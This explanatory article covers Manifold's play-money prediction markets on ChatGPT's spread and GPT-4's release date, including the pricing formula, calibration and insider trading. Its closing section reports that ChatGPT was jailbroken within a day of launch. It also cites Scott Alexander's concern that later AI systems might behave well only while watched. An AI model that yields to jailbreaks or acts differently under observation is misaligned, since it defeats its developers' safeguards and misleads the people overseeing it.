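# Manifold's prediction markets on ChatGPT and GPT-4, December 2022

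## How Manifold priced a question, and what was known when ChatGPT launched

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the following weeks, users of Manifold, a prediction market site that uses play money, bet on how widely ChatGPT would spread, when OpenAI would release GPT-4, its next large language model, and whether ChatGPT's safeguards could hold. Manifold's users trade shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A share's price works as a probability. If a share that pays 1 unit costs 0.30, anyone who thinks the event is more than 30% likely expects to gain by buying it, and anyone who thinks it is less likely expects to gain by betting against it.

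### Play money and rulings by the creator

The site dates from 2021, and in 2022 Manifold listed three team members, James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen. Its currency is mana (Ṁ). According to an early description on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, new users received Ṁ500 free, could buy more at Ṁ100 to the dollar, and could turn mana into charitable donations at the same rate. They could not turn it back into cash.

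People disagree about how hard users will work for play money. In December 2022, Scott Alexander argued in the *Prediction Market FAQ* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that there is a limit to the work anyone will do to earn it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), which reports an experiment the two economists later ran on the site, puts more weight on the donations, the public rankings and the accuracy statistics that Manifold showed each user. It also gives some evidence that the donations mattered. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation rate to a tenth, the number of gifts to the site's most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold within a week.

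Anyone could open a market on any question. The creator wrote the question and its resolution criteria (the conditions for a YES or a NO), chose a closing date and a starting probability, and paid a fee that became the market's first shares. Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (May 2022) gives the fee as Ṁ50, and a later version, *Guide to Market Types*, gives it as Ṁ100.

The creator also resolved the market, closing it with a ruling of YES, NO, N/A (which cancelled every trade and returned the bets) or a percentage. At a resolution of 30%, 100 YES shares paid Ṁ30 and 100 NO shares paid Ṁ70. Nothing forced creators to be fair. When the site was new, Alexander remarked in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that the other traders had no recourse if a creator cheated. By December he thought the danger was small, and estimated that most traders put the chance of dishonesty below 1% for well-known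 creators with a good reputation. Even honest creators, though, can interpret a vague question in unexpected ways. Strictly, a Manifold price estimates the chance that the creator will rule YES, which can differ considerably from the chance of the event if the criteria are loose.

### The pricing formula

On an ordinary exchange a buyer needs a seller. A small site cannot count on having one at hand, so Manifold used an automated market maker, a formula that always offers to trade and moves the price after each bet. It works on a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares, with a weight p between 0 and 1. Trading without fees leaves this quantity constant:

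y^p · n^(1−p)

and the market's probability is

pn / (pn + (1−p)y).

The fewer YES shares remain in the pool, the higher the price of YES. Rasooly and Rozzi describe a bet for the case p = 0.5, in which the rule amounts to keeping the product of y and n constant. A trader who wants YES pays in some mana. The system turns each Ṁ1 into one YES share and one NO share and adds both to the pool. It can do this without risk because each pair always pays exactly Ṁ1 in total. The trader then receives enough YES shares to return the product to its old value.

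Take a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, and a bet of Ṁ20 on YES:

| Stage | YES in pool | NO in pool | Product | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 50% |
| The Ṁ20 enters as 20 pairs | 120 | 120 | 14,400 | |
| The trader takes 36.7 YES shares | 83.3 | 120 | 10,000 | 59% |

The 83.3 is 10,000 divided by 120, and the new price is 120 / (120 + 83.3), or about 59%. The trader has paid roughly Ṁ0.545 per share, which is between the old price and the new one. If the event happens, the shares pay Ṁ36.7, a gain of Ṁ16.7; if it does not, the trader loses the Ṁ20. A second bet of the same size would buy only 31.9 shares and raise the price to 66%. Actual traders did a little worse, since Manifold's later guide sets a fee, paid to the creator, of 10% of the bet times one minus the new probability, or about Ṁ0.8 here.

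The weight p lets a market open at a price other than 50%. Suppose the creator pays Ṁ100, which makes 100 shares of each kind, and wants to start at 20%. With p fixed at 0.5, the pool could hold only 25 NO shares against its 100 YES shares, leaving the other 75 unused. Setting p to 0.2 gives a price of 20% with all 200 shares in use. The Ṁ20 bet on YES would then move the price from 20% to about 38%, an even larger jump than in the first example.

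The formula reproduces the recorded price of a real market in the dataset *manifold baseline curated v0*, on whether the podcaster Joe Rogan would interview a guest about Georgism, a school of thought on land taxes, in 2022. The market's pool held 996.05 YES and 103.74 NO shares with a weight of 0.2387, which gives a price of 3.16%. A design note by Manifold (2022) uses the same formulas and proposes a refinement that would let users supply shares for only a chosen range of prices. Manifold had not implemented it by December 21, so the simpler pool was still in use three weeks after ChatGPT came out.

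### How far one bet can move a price

In the pool of 100 and 100, a bet of Ṁ200, less than half of what a new user got for free, moves a question from 50% to 90%. In a pool ten times as large, the Ṁ20 bet would have moved the price from 50% to only 51%.

Other traders can push a wrong price back, and they profit by doing so. Alexander tested this on a market about whether Austin Chen would face a felony charge. He spent Ṁ200 to raise the price from 5% to 95%, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten that others had returned it to 5% within an hour. Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test between December 2023 and April 2024. In 817 Manifold markets, each with at least ten traders, they randomly raised the price by five points, lowered it by five points, or left it alone. Prices moved back fastest in the first week, but only part of the way, and the effect was still visible after 60 days.

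The two findings are consistent given what other traders saw. A 95% chance of a felony charge against someone with no known legal trouble is absurd, and traders can easily profit by correcting it. A shift of five points usually leaves a price that looks reasonable, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that this is why the effects of their bets lasted. Their model provides a further reason. In a simulated market of 11 traders with widely spread opinions, a push from 50% to 55% wore off by only about 40%, because the traders had limited funds and disagreed about the right price to begin with. Less of the push wore off when the simulated traders also treated the price itself as evidence of the truth.

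More traders made a market harder to move, both in the model and in the experiment. So a price of 59% means little by itself. In a market with two traders, it may reflect only one person's hunch and a Ṁ20 bet, while several hundred traders would have had many chances to correct it. Alexander said play-money markets usually have anywhere from single digits to thousands of traders; the markets in the experiment had 27 on average when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets. The number of traders can also mislead, since one user with a lot of mana may outweigh many others, a point raised in the discussion of *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*.

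### Calibration and the Brier score

Manifold's prices as a whole had a good reputation by the end of 2022. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events priced at 70% should happen. Sempere's *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022* reported in one line that Vincent Luczkow had analysed Manifold's markets and found them well calibrated. Rasooly and Rozzi reproduce more detailed data, running up to November 2023, in which markets priced near 40% resolved YES about 40% of the time.

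Market prices can easily score well shortly before resolution, because the news has often settled the question by then. The study *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* therefore compares prices at three points: three days after opening, halfway to resolution, and three days before resolution. It excludes markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, around a third of the total, so its results do not cover the thinnest markets.

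Manifold's overall calibration can't show whether its prices on a handful of questions about ChatGPT and GPT-4 were accurate, because calibration can only be judged over many questions. If ten unrelated markets each stand at 70% and every price is exactly right, between five and nine of them will resolve YES in about 92% of cases, so a result of five or seven would be only weak evidence about whether the prices were right. The AI markets were also related. An early release of GPT-4 would have decided several of them at once, and ten markets linked in this way provide not much more information than one. Sempere made the same objection to comparisons of forecasting sites after the 2022 American elections, because a good year for one party improves the results of every site that leans towards it.

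Calibration also doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. If 30% of all questions resolve YES, a site that prices every question at 30% is perfectly calibrated, but its prices don't help anyone tell which questions will resolve YES. The Brier score does measure this. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

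Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports a comparison by Nikos Bosse of 64 questions that were open both on Manifold and on Metaculus, a site where forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading. Manifold's average score was 0.107 and Metaculus's was 0.084. Bosse did not adjust for Metaculus having more forecasters, so the gap may reflect crowd size more than method. The same post cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo in which Metaculus scored 0.160 on questions about AI, against 0.248 for a crude guess from past frequencies. This improvement was smaller than the one forecasters achieved on the average topic.

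### What traders knew in the first days of December

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a "research preview" and made it free during the preview. Anyone with an OpenAI account could try it (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, 2022). Traders could therefore test the product before betting on it, which is rarely possible with questions about elections or wars. The launch post included no figure for how many people were using it.

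OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning an existing model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. It used example conversations written by human trainers and their rankings of alternative answers. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, and that slightly rewording a question could turn a refusal to answer into a correct reply. It also said that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" despite its training, and expected its separate content filter to miss some cases. On launch day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) found that some safeguards worked, but also reported that one user had obtained a story on the health benefits of crushed glass.

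The machine-learning conference NeurIPS was meeting in New Orleans the week ChatGPT launched, and VentureBeat reported that some attendees expected OpenAI to reveal details of GPT-4 there. OpenAI instead released text-davinci-003, another model in the GPT-3.5 series, on the Monday and ChatGPT on the Wednesday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the chatbot an early demo with many limitations. The launch post mentioned "more capable systems" to come, without a name or date. Unless they had inside information, people pricing a GPT-4 market in early December had to rely on rumour and OpenAI's past habits.

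### What the surviving records can prove

Finding out what traders thought in December 2022 requires a dated price history or a price that somebody wrote down at the time. A resolved market's last price comes from the final moments of trading, when the answer may already have been public, so it can be far from the December price. The last price also doesn't determine the outcome, which is recorded in a separate field. In the Joe Rogan record, the last price is 3.16% and the resolution is NO, but the market's creator could also have ruled YES at that price.

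Markets are also hard to date because saved copies of their pages often lack the opening date, or give a day and month with no year. One stored Manifold page, on whether the rival site Polymarket is more accurate, shows "44% chance" and "Jul 31" at the top, without a year. Lists of AI markets on other websites are useful for finding titles, but a title on a list doesn't establish when the market opened or what it cost to bet. The term "launch market" therefore covers only Manifold markets that a dated record shows to have opened between November 30 and December 31, 2022.

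## Markets on how fast ChatGPT would spread

The simplest measure of how fast ChatGPT spread is its number of users. No dated record shows that a Manifold market on a user milestone, such as 10 million or 100 million, opened in December 2022. Such a market would have been hard to resolve, because only OpenAI could count ChatGPT's users directly and it published very little.

### Where the early user numbers came from

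News reports often repeated that ChatGPT gained a million users in under a week and 100 million in under two months. Korzekwa (2023) checked both figures in *How popular is ChatGPT?* for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The only source Korzekwa could find for the first figure was a Twitter post by Sam Altman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the post, but noted that it was imprecise and came from one person with an incentive to promote the product.

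Altman's remarks about user numbers were still hard for market creators to use years later. According to eMarketer's *ChatGPT's path to 1 billion users*, he said in April 2025 that up to 10% of the world's people, or about 800 million, used ChatGPT. Four months later, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said it was on track for 700 million weekly users (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman may have been counting something broader than weekly use, but a market creator would have had to guess what he meant.

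The figure of 100 million came from outside OpenAI. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), which summarises a Reuters story from February 2, 2023, gives estimates by the investment bank UBS of 57 million users by the end of December and about 100 million monthly users by the end of January. Korzekwa found that reports of the 100 million all seemed to go back to Similarweb, a web analytics company, and accepted the number for the time being. The creator of a market on 10 million users by December 31 would therefore have had to wait a month for the UBS estimate, then decide whether a bank's estimate was good enough to resolve the market.

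The definition of a user also matters. ITIF reports an average of 13 million unique users a day alongside the 100 million a month, so a market on 50 million users by the end of January would resolve YES on the monthly count and NO on the daily one. The figures OpenAI published later mostly counted weekly users. eMarketer dates the first 100 million weekly users to November 2023, about nine months later than UBS dated its 100 million.

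The claim that ChatGPT grew faster than any app before it was wrong. Korzekwa traced it to a UBS analyst's comment that "we cannot remember an app scaling at this pace", which others had turned into a record. ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users, while Pokémon GO, a mobile game released in July 2016, took 27. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users after a month.

The comparison is rough, since the figure for Pokémon GO counts downloads, which usually exceed monthly users, and Korzekwa interpolated some of the dates. Pokémon GO also had months of publicity before its release, whereas Korzekwa found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before it launched. ChatGPT still grew much faster than TikTok, which took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, which took two and a half years, according to ITIF.

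A later Manifold market on whether OpenAI would have more than 300 million weekly active users by March 30, 2024, avoided some of these problems by naming the unit. Accrue, a site that lists Manifold creators and their markets, shows it as resolved with a last price of 3%. The low price was sensible because, by eMarketer's figures, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users four months before the deadline and did not reach 300 million until December 2024.

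### Would Bing get ChatGPT?

Traders could also bet on whether other companies would build ChatGPT into their products. To settle such a question, someone has to decide what counts as ChatGPT, rather than count its users. The Manifold user Reality Quotient asked about Microsoft's search engine in a market titled "Will Bing integrate ChatGPT from OpenAI before the end of 2023'Q1?". Accrue lists it as resolved, with 136 traders and a last price of 91%. The listing has no opening date, price history, criteria or ruling, so the market can't count as a launch market, and the 91% doesn't show what traders believed in December.

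The market may have opened in January, judging by its deadline. Early that month, Fortune (2023) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had agreed to let Microsoft put ChatGPT into Bing, possibly before the end of March. The market's title has the same period. But Reality Quotient also used quarter-ends as deadlines for several unrelated markets, so the match may be a coincidence.

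Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023, well before the deadline. Whether it had "integrated ChatGPT" depends on how strictly one reads the title:

- If ChatGPT means the product OpenAI released in November, or the GPT-3.5 model behind it, the answer is no. gHacks' *Microsoft reveals how it integrated OpenAI's GPT model into Bing* reports an account by Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, in which OpenAI showed Microsoft a newer and much more powerful model in the summer of 2022. Microsoft began exploring how to use that model in Bing, so the project was under way before ChatGPT existed. The model turned out to be GPT-4.
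- If ChatGPT means OpenAI's chatbot technology in general, the answer is yes. On February 10, Fortune wrote that Microsoft had built an upgraded version of ChatGPT's technology into Bing. Semafor's *A list of all the new AI chatbots from Google, Bing, Baidu* was more careful and called it updated software from the company behind ChatGPT.

The looser reading seems better, because the rumour in January was about a chatbot inside Bing, and few people who bet on it would have cared which version of the model Microsoft used. A YES ruling is therefore most likely. The last price is consistent with that, though it doesn't prove it.

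If traders were still betting after February 7, doubt about the wording might explain why the price stopped at 91% rather than closer to 100%. But the last trade could equally have come before the launch, when the timing was still uncertain.

"Integrate" is vague too, because Microsoft at first admitted people to the new Bing from a waitlist. In *Will Microsoft's AI-powered "new Bing" be available to the public*, a question on the forecasting site INFER, 114 forecasters gave a final probability of 62% that it would be by April 30, 2023. On March 19, Microsoft changed the main button on the sign-up page from "Join the Waitlist" to "Sign in to chat". INFER's staff counted this as public access, although Microsoft still called the product a preview and some users reported that they couldn't get in. In their published explanation, they acknowledged that the case was not clear-cut. By their reasoning,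 the new Bing was public 12 days before Reality Quotient's deadline, so even a creator who required public access could have ruled YES.

Reality Quotient created a market on whether Bing would have a chatbot in its search before Google did. It had 22 traders and a last price of 98%. This market didn't depend on which model Microsoft used. Google announced its chatbot Bard in the same week as the new Bing, but *Google and Microsoft Both Announce AI-Powered Search* reports that Google showed only sample output from Bard and hinted at unspecified changes to its search engine. Microsoft previewed a working version of Bing with the chatbot included. That makes YES the natural ruling, though the listing doesn't record one.

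The same creator's market on whether Microsoft would fix Bing's "unhinged" chatbot by April 1 had nine traders and a last price of 98%. Users had quickly found the chatbot prone to strange outbursts, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, as *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search* describes. The creator had to judge whether that limit solved the problem or only hid it.

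### Free access and an API

Two questions on Metaculus have clearer records. *Will OpenAI's ChatGPT be available for free public use* (2022) opened on December 26, 2022, and concerned access on January 31, 2023. It drew 161 forecasters, ended at 99% and resolved YES on February 1. *Will OpenAI release a public API for programmatically querying ChatGPT* had a deadline of April 1, 2023. An API lets other programs use a service, so this one would let other companies build ChatGPT into their products. The question drew 62 forecasters, ended at 67% and also resolved YES. Its record has no opening date.

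These final forecasts have Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.108. The first was easy to achieve, since the answer was all but known by the end of January. Metaculus's own baseline score covers a question's whole life. If the event happens, a forecast of p earns

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

at each moment, and the site averages this over time. A constant 50% earns 0 and complete certainty in the right answer earns 100. A steady 99% would have earned 98.6 on the free-access question, but Metaculus shows 73.1, which is what a steady 83% would have earned. The API question scored 29.9, equivalent to a steady 61.5%. The crowd was probably less sure of both outcomes earlier on, although a period without any crowd forecast would also lower the score.

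Forecasters had some reason to doubt that ChatGPT would stay free. ITIF reported in February that heavy traffic often overloaded ChatGPT's servers, and that OpenAI was testing a $20 monthly subscription. ChatGPT would still be free if OpenAI added a paid plan alongside the free one, but it might not be if free use were strictly limited. Struct's *Will ChatGPT remain free through April 30* preserves the criteria of a real-money market, under which a daily or weekly cap on free use would mean NO, but cutting users off at times of high demand would not. That market had just 43 traders.

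### One billion users in 2025

By 2025 OpenAI was publishing user numbers regularly, but traders still argued over what they meant. Manifold's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users in 2025?* had 301 traders and stood at 20% on December 23, 2025, eight days before its deadline. Its criteria list OpenAI as the main source but allow a consensus of other reputable sources, including Similarweb and Sensor Tower, another analytics firm. Struct's *Will ChatGPT reach 1B monthly active users in 2025* records a real-money market with 1,023 traders and identically worded criteria, including the slip "during by December 31".

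The criteria required a monthly figure, but traders had an estimate of up to 900 million weekly users. Monthly users include everyone who used ChatGPT in any week of that month, so the monthly figure must be at least as high. With 900 million weekly users, it reaches a billion only if weekly users make up no more than 90% of monthly users. The creator thought 70–90% was normal for popular apps, and on December 20 called 900 million weekly users strong evidence for YES. Two days later, the creator began to worry that the count included programs using OpenAI's API, and said the YES side had to show that the users were human.

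One trader tried to calculate the ratio. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published an estimate that 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users were active on a given day. Suppose every user has the same chance p of using ChatGPT on any day, independently of other days. Then the share of monthly users who are active in a given week is

(1 − (1 − p)^7) / (1 − (1 − p)^30)

With p at 0.36, weekly users are 95.6% of monthly users, so 900 million weekly users imply 941 million monthly users. The calculation's author concluded from it that the answer was NO.

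Another trader objected that people don't all use ChatGPT equally often. The objection is a good one and changes the answer, because the daily figure alone isn't enough to work it out. Suppose 30% of monthly users come every day, 35% once a week and 35% once a month. About 36% of them are still active on a given day, but only 73% are active in a given week, so 900 million weekly users would mean 1.23 billion a month.

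The saved copy of the market predates the deadline, so it doesn't show how the market resolved. OpenAI's announcements favour NO. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026), but it did not announce 900 million until late February 2026 (eWeek, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, 2026). On July 31, 2026, it announced more than a billion "active users", which doesn't specify whether the count is weekly or monthly (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*).

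Some evidence also supports YES. Sherwood News' *ChatGPT hit 1 billion users nearly twice as fast as TikTok did* cites Sensor Tower's data, according to which the mobile app reached a billion monthly users in three years. That would be November 2025, just before the deadline, if the three years are counted from ChatGPT's launch, but May 2026, after the deadline, if they are counted from the mobile app's release.

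OpenAI's latest official figure, given at a press briefing, is more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported it on December 3, 2026, citing Bloomberg. The number of people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a study in which OpenAI acknowledges that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

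## Markets on when GPT-4 would be released

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. A market on whether it would be released by the end of February would therefore have resolved NO, while one with a deadline at the end of March would have resolved YES. Manifold's users were trading on the release date before the end of 2022. But no dated record shows the opening day or a December price for any of these markets, so none qualifies as a launch market.

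### Forecasts from before and after ChatGPT

Barnett (2021) posted the question *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* on Metaculus in June 2021, long before ChatGPT's release. Its 37 forecasters collectively predicted August 21, 2022, which was 205 days too early. The question stopped taking forecasts in September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous on January 1, 2023, ten weeks before GPT-4 came out.

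In December 2022, Scott Alexander announced a forecasting contest with 50 questions about 2023, including whether OpenAI would release GPT-4 that year. Manifold and Metaculus had both agreed to use the same questions, according to his *2023 Prediction Contest*. Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) started on December 21 but hid its forecasts until January 10, so Manifold's traders could not copy them at first. Manifold's version may also have opened in December, but its earliest recorded price is from mid-February.

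That price comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who bet on most of the contest's questions and reviewed his bets in *2023 prediction evaluations*. He spent Ṁ500 on YES, which raised the price to 91%, because he thought neither OpenAI nor Microsoft cared enough about safety concerns to hold GPT-4 back. He made a profit of Ṁ58. If this was his only trade in the market, he bought about 558 shares at an average price of 89.6%, and Manifold's pricing formula implies the market was at about 88% before his bet.

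The Brier score is 0.014 for a price of 88% and 0.008 for 91%. Mowshowitz later thought the price should have been above 95%, which would have scored less than 0.003. One outcome isn't enough to tell which price was right. His 558 shares were worth Ṁ530 on average if the true probability was 95%, a gain of Ṁ30, but only Ṁ491 if it was 88%, a loss of Ṁ9.

Mowshowitz attributes some odd prices on other year-long markets to an "interest rate", the return traders want for leaving their mana tied up until December. In this market, YES bettors would be paid as soon as GPT-4 came out, while NO bettors had to wait until the end of the year. Waiting should have discouraged bets on NO and made the price too high, so the interest rate doesn't explain why the price was too low, if it was.

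Metaculus' *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* had 151 forecasters, ended at 99.9% and resolved YES. The crowd's baseline score is only 17.0, probably because GPT-4 was released early in the year. A steady forecast of 56% over the question's whole life would earn the same score, but the crowd is unlikely to have been that unsure when Manifold stood near 90%. If the question ran from December 21 to the end of 2023 and forecasters earned nothing after March 14, they could earn points for only 22% of that time. A score of 17.0 would then correspond to a steady forecast of about 85%, close to Manifold's probability.

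Alexander's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) places Metaculus in the 99.5th percentile of contestants over the whole contest and Manifold in the 89th. Manifold's markets averaged around 150 traders, and Alexander calculated that the median guess of 150 randomly chosen contestants would have beaten the markets' prices.

### Why the price fell in the new year and jumped in March

On the markets with nearer deadlines, Manifold's users were optimistic about an early release in late 2022, and prices declined in the new year. A decline of this kind doesn't require bad news. Suppose traders think a release is equally likely in every week, and a market with T weeks left stands at P. If t weeks remain and nothing has happened, the price should be

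1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

A market that stood at 70% with 13 weeks to go should fall to 48% with seven weeks left. A market with a full year to run would drop only from 88% on January 1 to about 85% over the same six weeks. A falling price on a market with a March deadline therefore shows only that some of the time for a release had passed, not that traders had lost confidence in GPT-4.

In February the price spiked when Microsoft launched the new Bing, because traders suspected that its chatbot was GPT-4. Large bets on YES pushed the price up again at other times that month, and each time it fell back. The release was still in doubt at the start of March. On March 9, Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said publicly at a company event that GPT-4 was about to come out. The price jumped, and OpenAI released the model five days later.

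### Was Bing already running on GPT-4?

Manifold also had a market on whether Bing's chatbot was GPT-4. It stayed between 50% and 60%, although the answer was yes. Users could test the chatbot, but they had no GPT-4 to compare it with, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had said which model it used. Some traders in another market, on a puzzle called Monty Fall, expected GPT-4 to be more capable than Bing's chatbot.

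The secret also created a problem for the release markets. If Bing ran on GPT-4, some of the public had been using the model since February 7, and someone who had bet on a release by the end of February could have argued afterwards that they had won.

Struct's *will openai release gpt 4 by may 31* preserves the criteria of a real-money market, which show how careful wording could deal with this. A product counted if it was explicitly named GPT-4 or if it followed GPT-3 as GPT-3 had followed GPT-2. A closed beta did not count, and OpenAI's website was the main source. Bing's chatbot might have qualified as a successor, but in February it had a waitlist and OpenAI had not announced the model, so it probably would not have counted as a release. This made no difference to the outcome of a market with a May 31 deadline, but it could have decided the ruling on one that closed at the end of February.

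### Traders who said they had inside information

A Manifold employee offered another explanation for February's large YES bets. People at two social events had told the employee that they were trading on the GPT-4 markets with inside information. One of them had reportedly bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost because OpenAI delayed the launch.

Bets like these can make a market's price more accurate. When someone who knows the planned launch date buys YES, the price rises, and everyone else learns something that OpenAI hasn't announced. Because Manifold uses play money, the informed trader has little to gain financially. But a trader who knows the plan can still be wrong about what will happen, as the reported loss shows.

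The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that a bankroll grows as fast as possible in the long run, makes the mistake clear. It recommends staking this share of one's money on YES, where q is the trader's own probability and m is the market's:

(q − m) / (1 − m)

If the market is at 40% and the insider thinks the launch has a 70% chance of meeting the deadline, the right stake is half the bankroll. Under the rule, the insider should stake everything only when q, the insider's probability, is 100%, and few software launches are that certain.

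Other traders see a large bet without knowing who made it or why. Suppose half of such bets come from insiders whose launch plans hold 70% of the time, and half come from people who know nothing, which leaves the chance of a launch at 40%. A trader should then estimate 55%, the average of the two. A trader who assumes that every large bet comes from an insider will estimate 70%, which is too high. Even the random bets in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment had a lasting effect on Manifold's prices.

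The February spikes are also weak evidence of insiders, because a patient insider would avoid causing a spike. As the employee pointed out, it is cheaper to place a limit order, an instruction to buy only up to a stated price. Spending Ṁ200 at once in a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares costs an average of 75% per share, because the purchase pushes the price from 50% to 90%. A limit order at 51% would buy almost 50% more shares for the same money, if enough people were willing to bet NO at that price. It would also hold the price steady while it filled, so an insider's trading might look like a flat line.

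The Bing market is another reason for doubt. Anyone at OpenAI or Microsoft who knew the launch date would probably also have known what Bing was running on, and could have made an easy profit by buying YES at 55%, yet the price hardly moved. Perhaps the insiders didn't trade there, hid their trades well, or knew less than they said. The accounts were anonymous, so even the employee, who suspected that insiders had made some of the large bets, couldn't link the people at the parties to particular trades.

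### A better-documented case: the statement on extinction risk

Insiders' behaviour is clearer in a Manifold market from May 2023, because several of them later explained what they had done. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Sam Altman and the heads of two other leading AI companies. Ten days earlier, a user who already knew about the statement had opened a market on whether a well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, and two more for June and July.

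Traders quickly bet the May market down from 50% to 10%. One user, who followed AI closely but only suspected that a letter was coming, kept buying YES. Bets of around Ṁ300 caused visible spikes. On May 23, another trader, who had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date, told two friends, and all three bet heavily on YES. The first buyer then recognised some of the traders, contacted them privately and learned the date.

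Several of these insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheap shares. They and others filled the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that the price was high only because of the joke. The price settled near 50%, even though several traders knew the answer.

Jack, an experienced forecaster, was 95% sure that insiders were trading, but noticed that the most prominent buyer was paying up to 90% for YES in the June and July markets and mostly only 30–40% in the May one. He reasonably inferred that the date was uncertain, put the chance of publication in May at 55%, and bet on NO in the May market. He lost a sizeable amount, though his YES shares in the later markets recovered part of it.

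On the morning of publication the price was still 59%. The AI researcher Katja Grace had signed the statement and heard a rumour about what time it would be released, but waited until it was public before betting. Her bet raised the price to 92% and came 24 minutes before CAIS announced the statement on Twitter.

The May market's price was therefore informative, since 50–60% was far above the 10% that uninformed traders had thought right. But it reflected much less than the best-informed traders knew, because they profited from keeping it low. A GPT-4 insider would have had the same incentive. However, the claims about GPT-4 rest on two conversations, whereas the people in the May market later described their information and trades, and the statement appeared when they had expected it.

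CAIS asked the creator of the May market to delete it, fearing that a leak would spoil the announcement before the press material was ready. The creator sold his shares and asked Manifold about deletion, but Manifold had no policy of removing markets to protect secrets. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said afterwards that the market had created an unnecessary risk. The public seems to gain little from learning about a statement a week early, and leaks of this kind give organisations a reason to tell fewer people about their plans. The same applies to a model launch, although a forecast of GPT-4's release could have helped companies decide whether to build on an older model.

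### "A big deal"

The title of one Manifold market was a prediction that GPT-4 would be released "in the next couple months" and would be "a big deal". Accrue's *Manifold Creator* page for the user Matt C. Wilson lists the market as resolved, with 37 traders and a last price of 99%. It was the first in a numbered series of AI predictions, which also covered subjects such as internet search, driverless cars and humanoid robots. The series appears to come from the list of AI predictions for 2023 that the investor Rob Toews published in Forbes in December 2022. That would be consistent with the market opening in late December or January, but the page doesn't show when it opened or whether it resolved YES or NO.

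A claim that requires two things to be true can't be more likely than the less likely of the two. A trader who gave GPT-4 a 60% chance of arriving in time, and a 90% chance of being a big deal if it did, should have priced the market at 54%. With the market at 99%, traders must have been almost certain that the creator would accept both parts.

The timing was the weaker part. Even counted from December 31, the release took 73 days, more than two months. But people often use "a couple" loosely, and a creator who wanted a strict deadline would probably have named one. Few people would have denied that GPT-4 was a big deal, so the most likely explanation for the price is that the creator read the question generously and ruled YES.

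Traders were much less sure about other predictions in the series. The claim that search would change more in 2023 than at any time since the early 2000s ended at 55% with 128 traders, and one about "LLMOps" becoming a new industry buzzword ended at 47%. Both markets had more traders than the GPT-4 one, but that didn't resolve how much search had to change or when a word counted as trendy.

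## Markets on jailbreaks and on whether rapid progress would continue

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Users jailbroke ChatGPT within a day of its release, and people disagreed about what this meant for OpenAI's control over its product.

### Did OpenAI know?

Scott Alexander concluded in December 2022 that the world's leading AI companies could not control their systems. OpenAI had worked hard to train ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, but it still did things OpenAI didn't want. Alexander compared this with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. Redwood needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, but that the rate might never reach zero.

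If the rate did keep halving, cutting it to a thousandth would take ten halvings, or about 60,000 examples. Even that might not be enough for a product with millions of users. If each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability f, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures.

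Alexander still expected OpenAI to solve its immediate publicity problem. He thought its chatbots might reach the usual standard of computer security within months or years, with only intelligence agencies and a few obsessives able to break them. He worried more about later systems, which could cause a disaster by failing once or might behave well only while people were watching.

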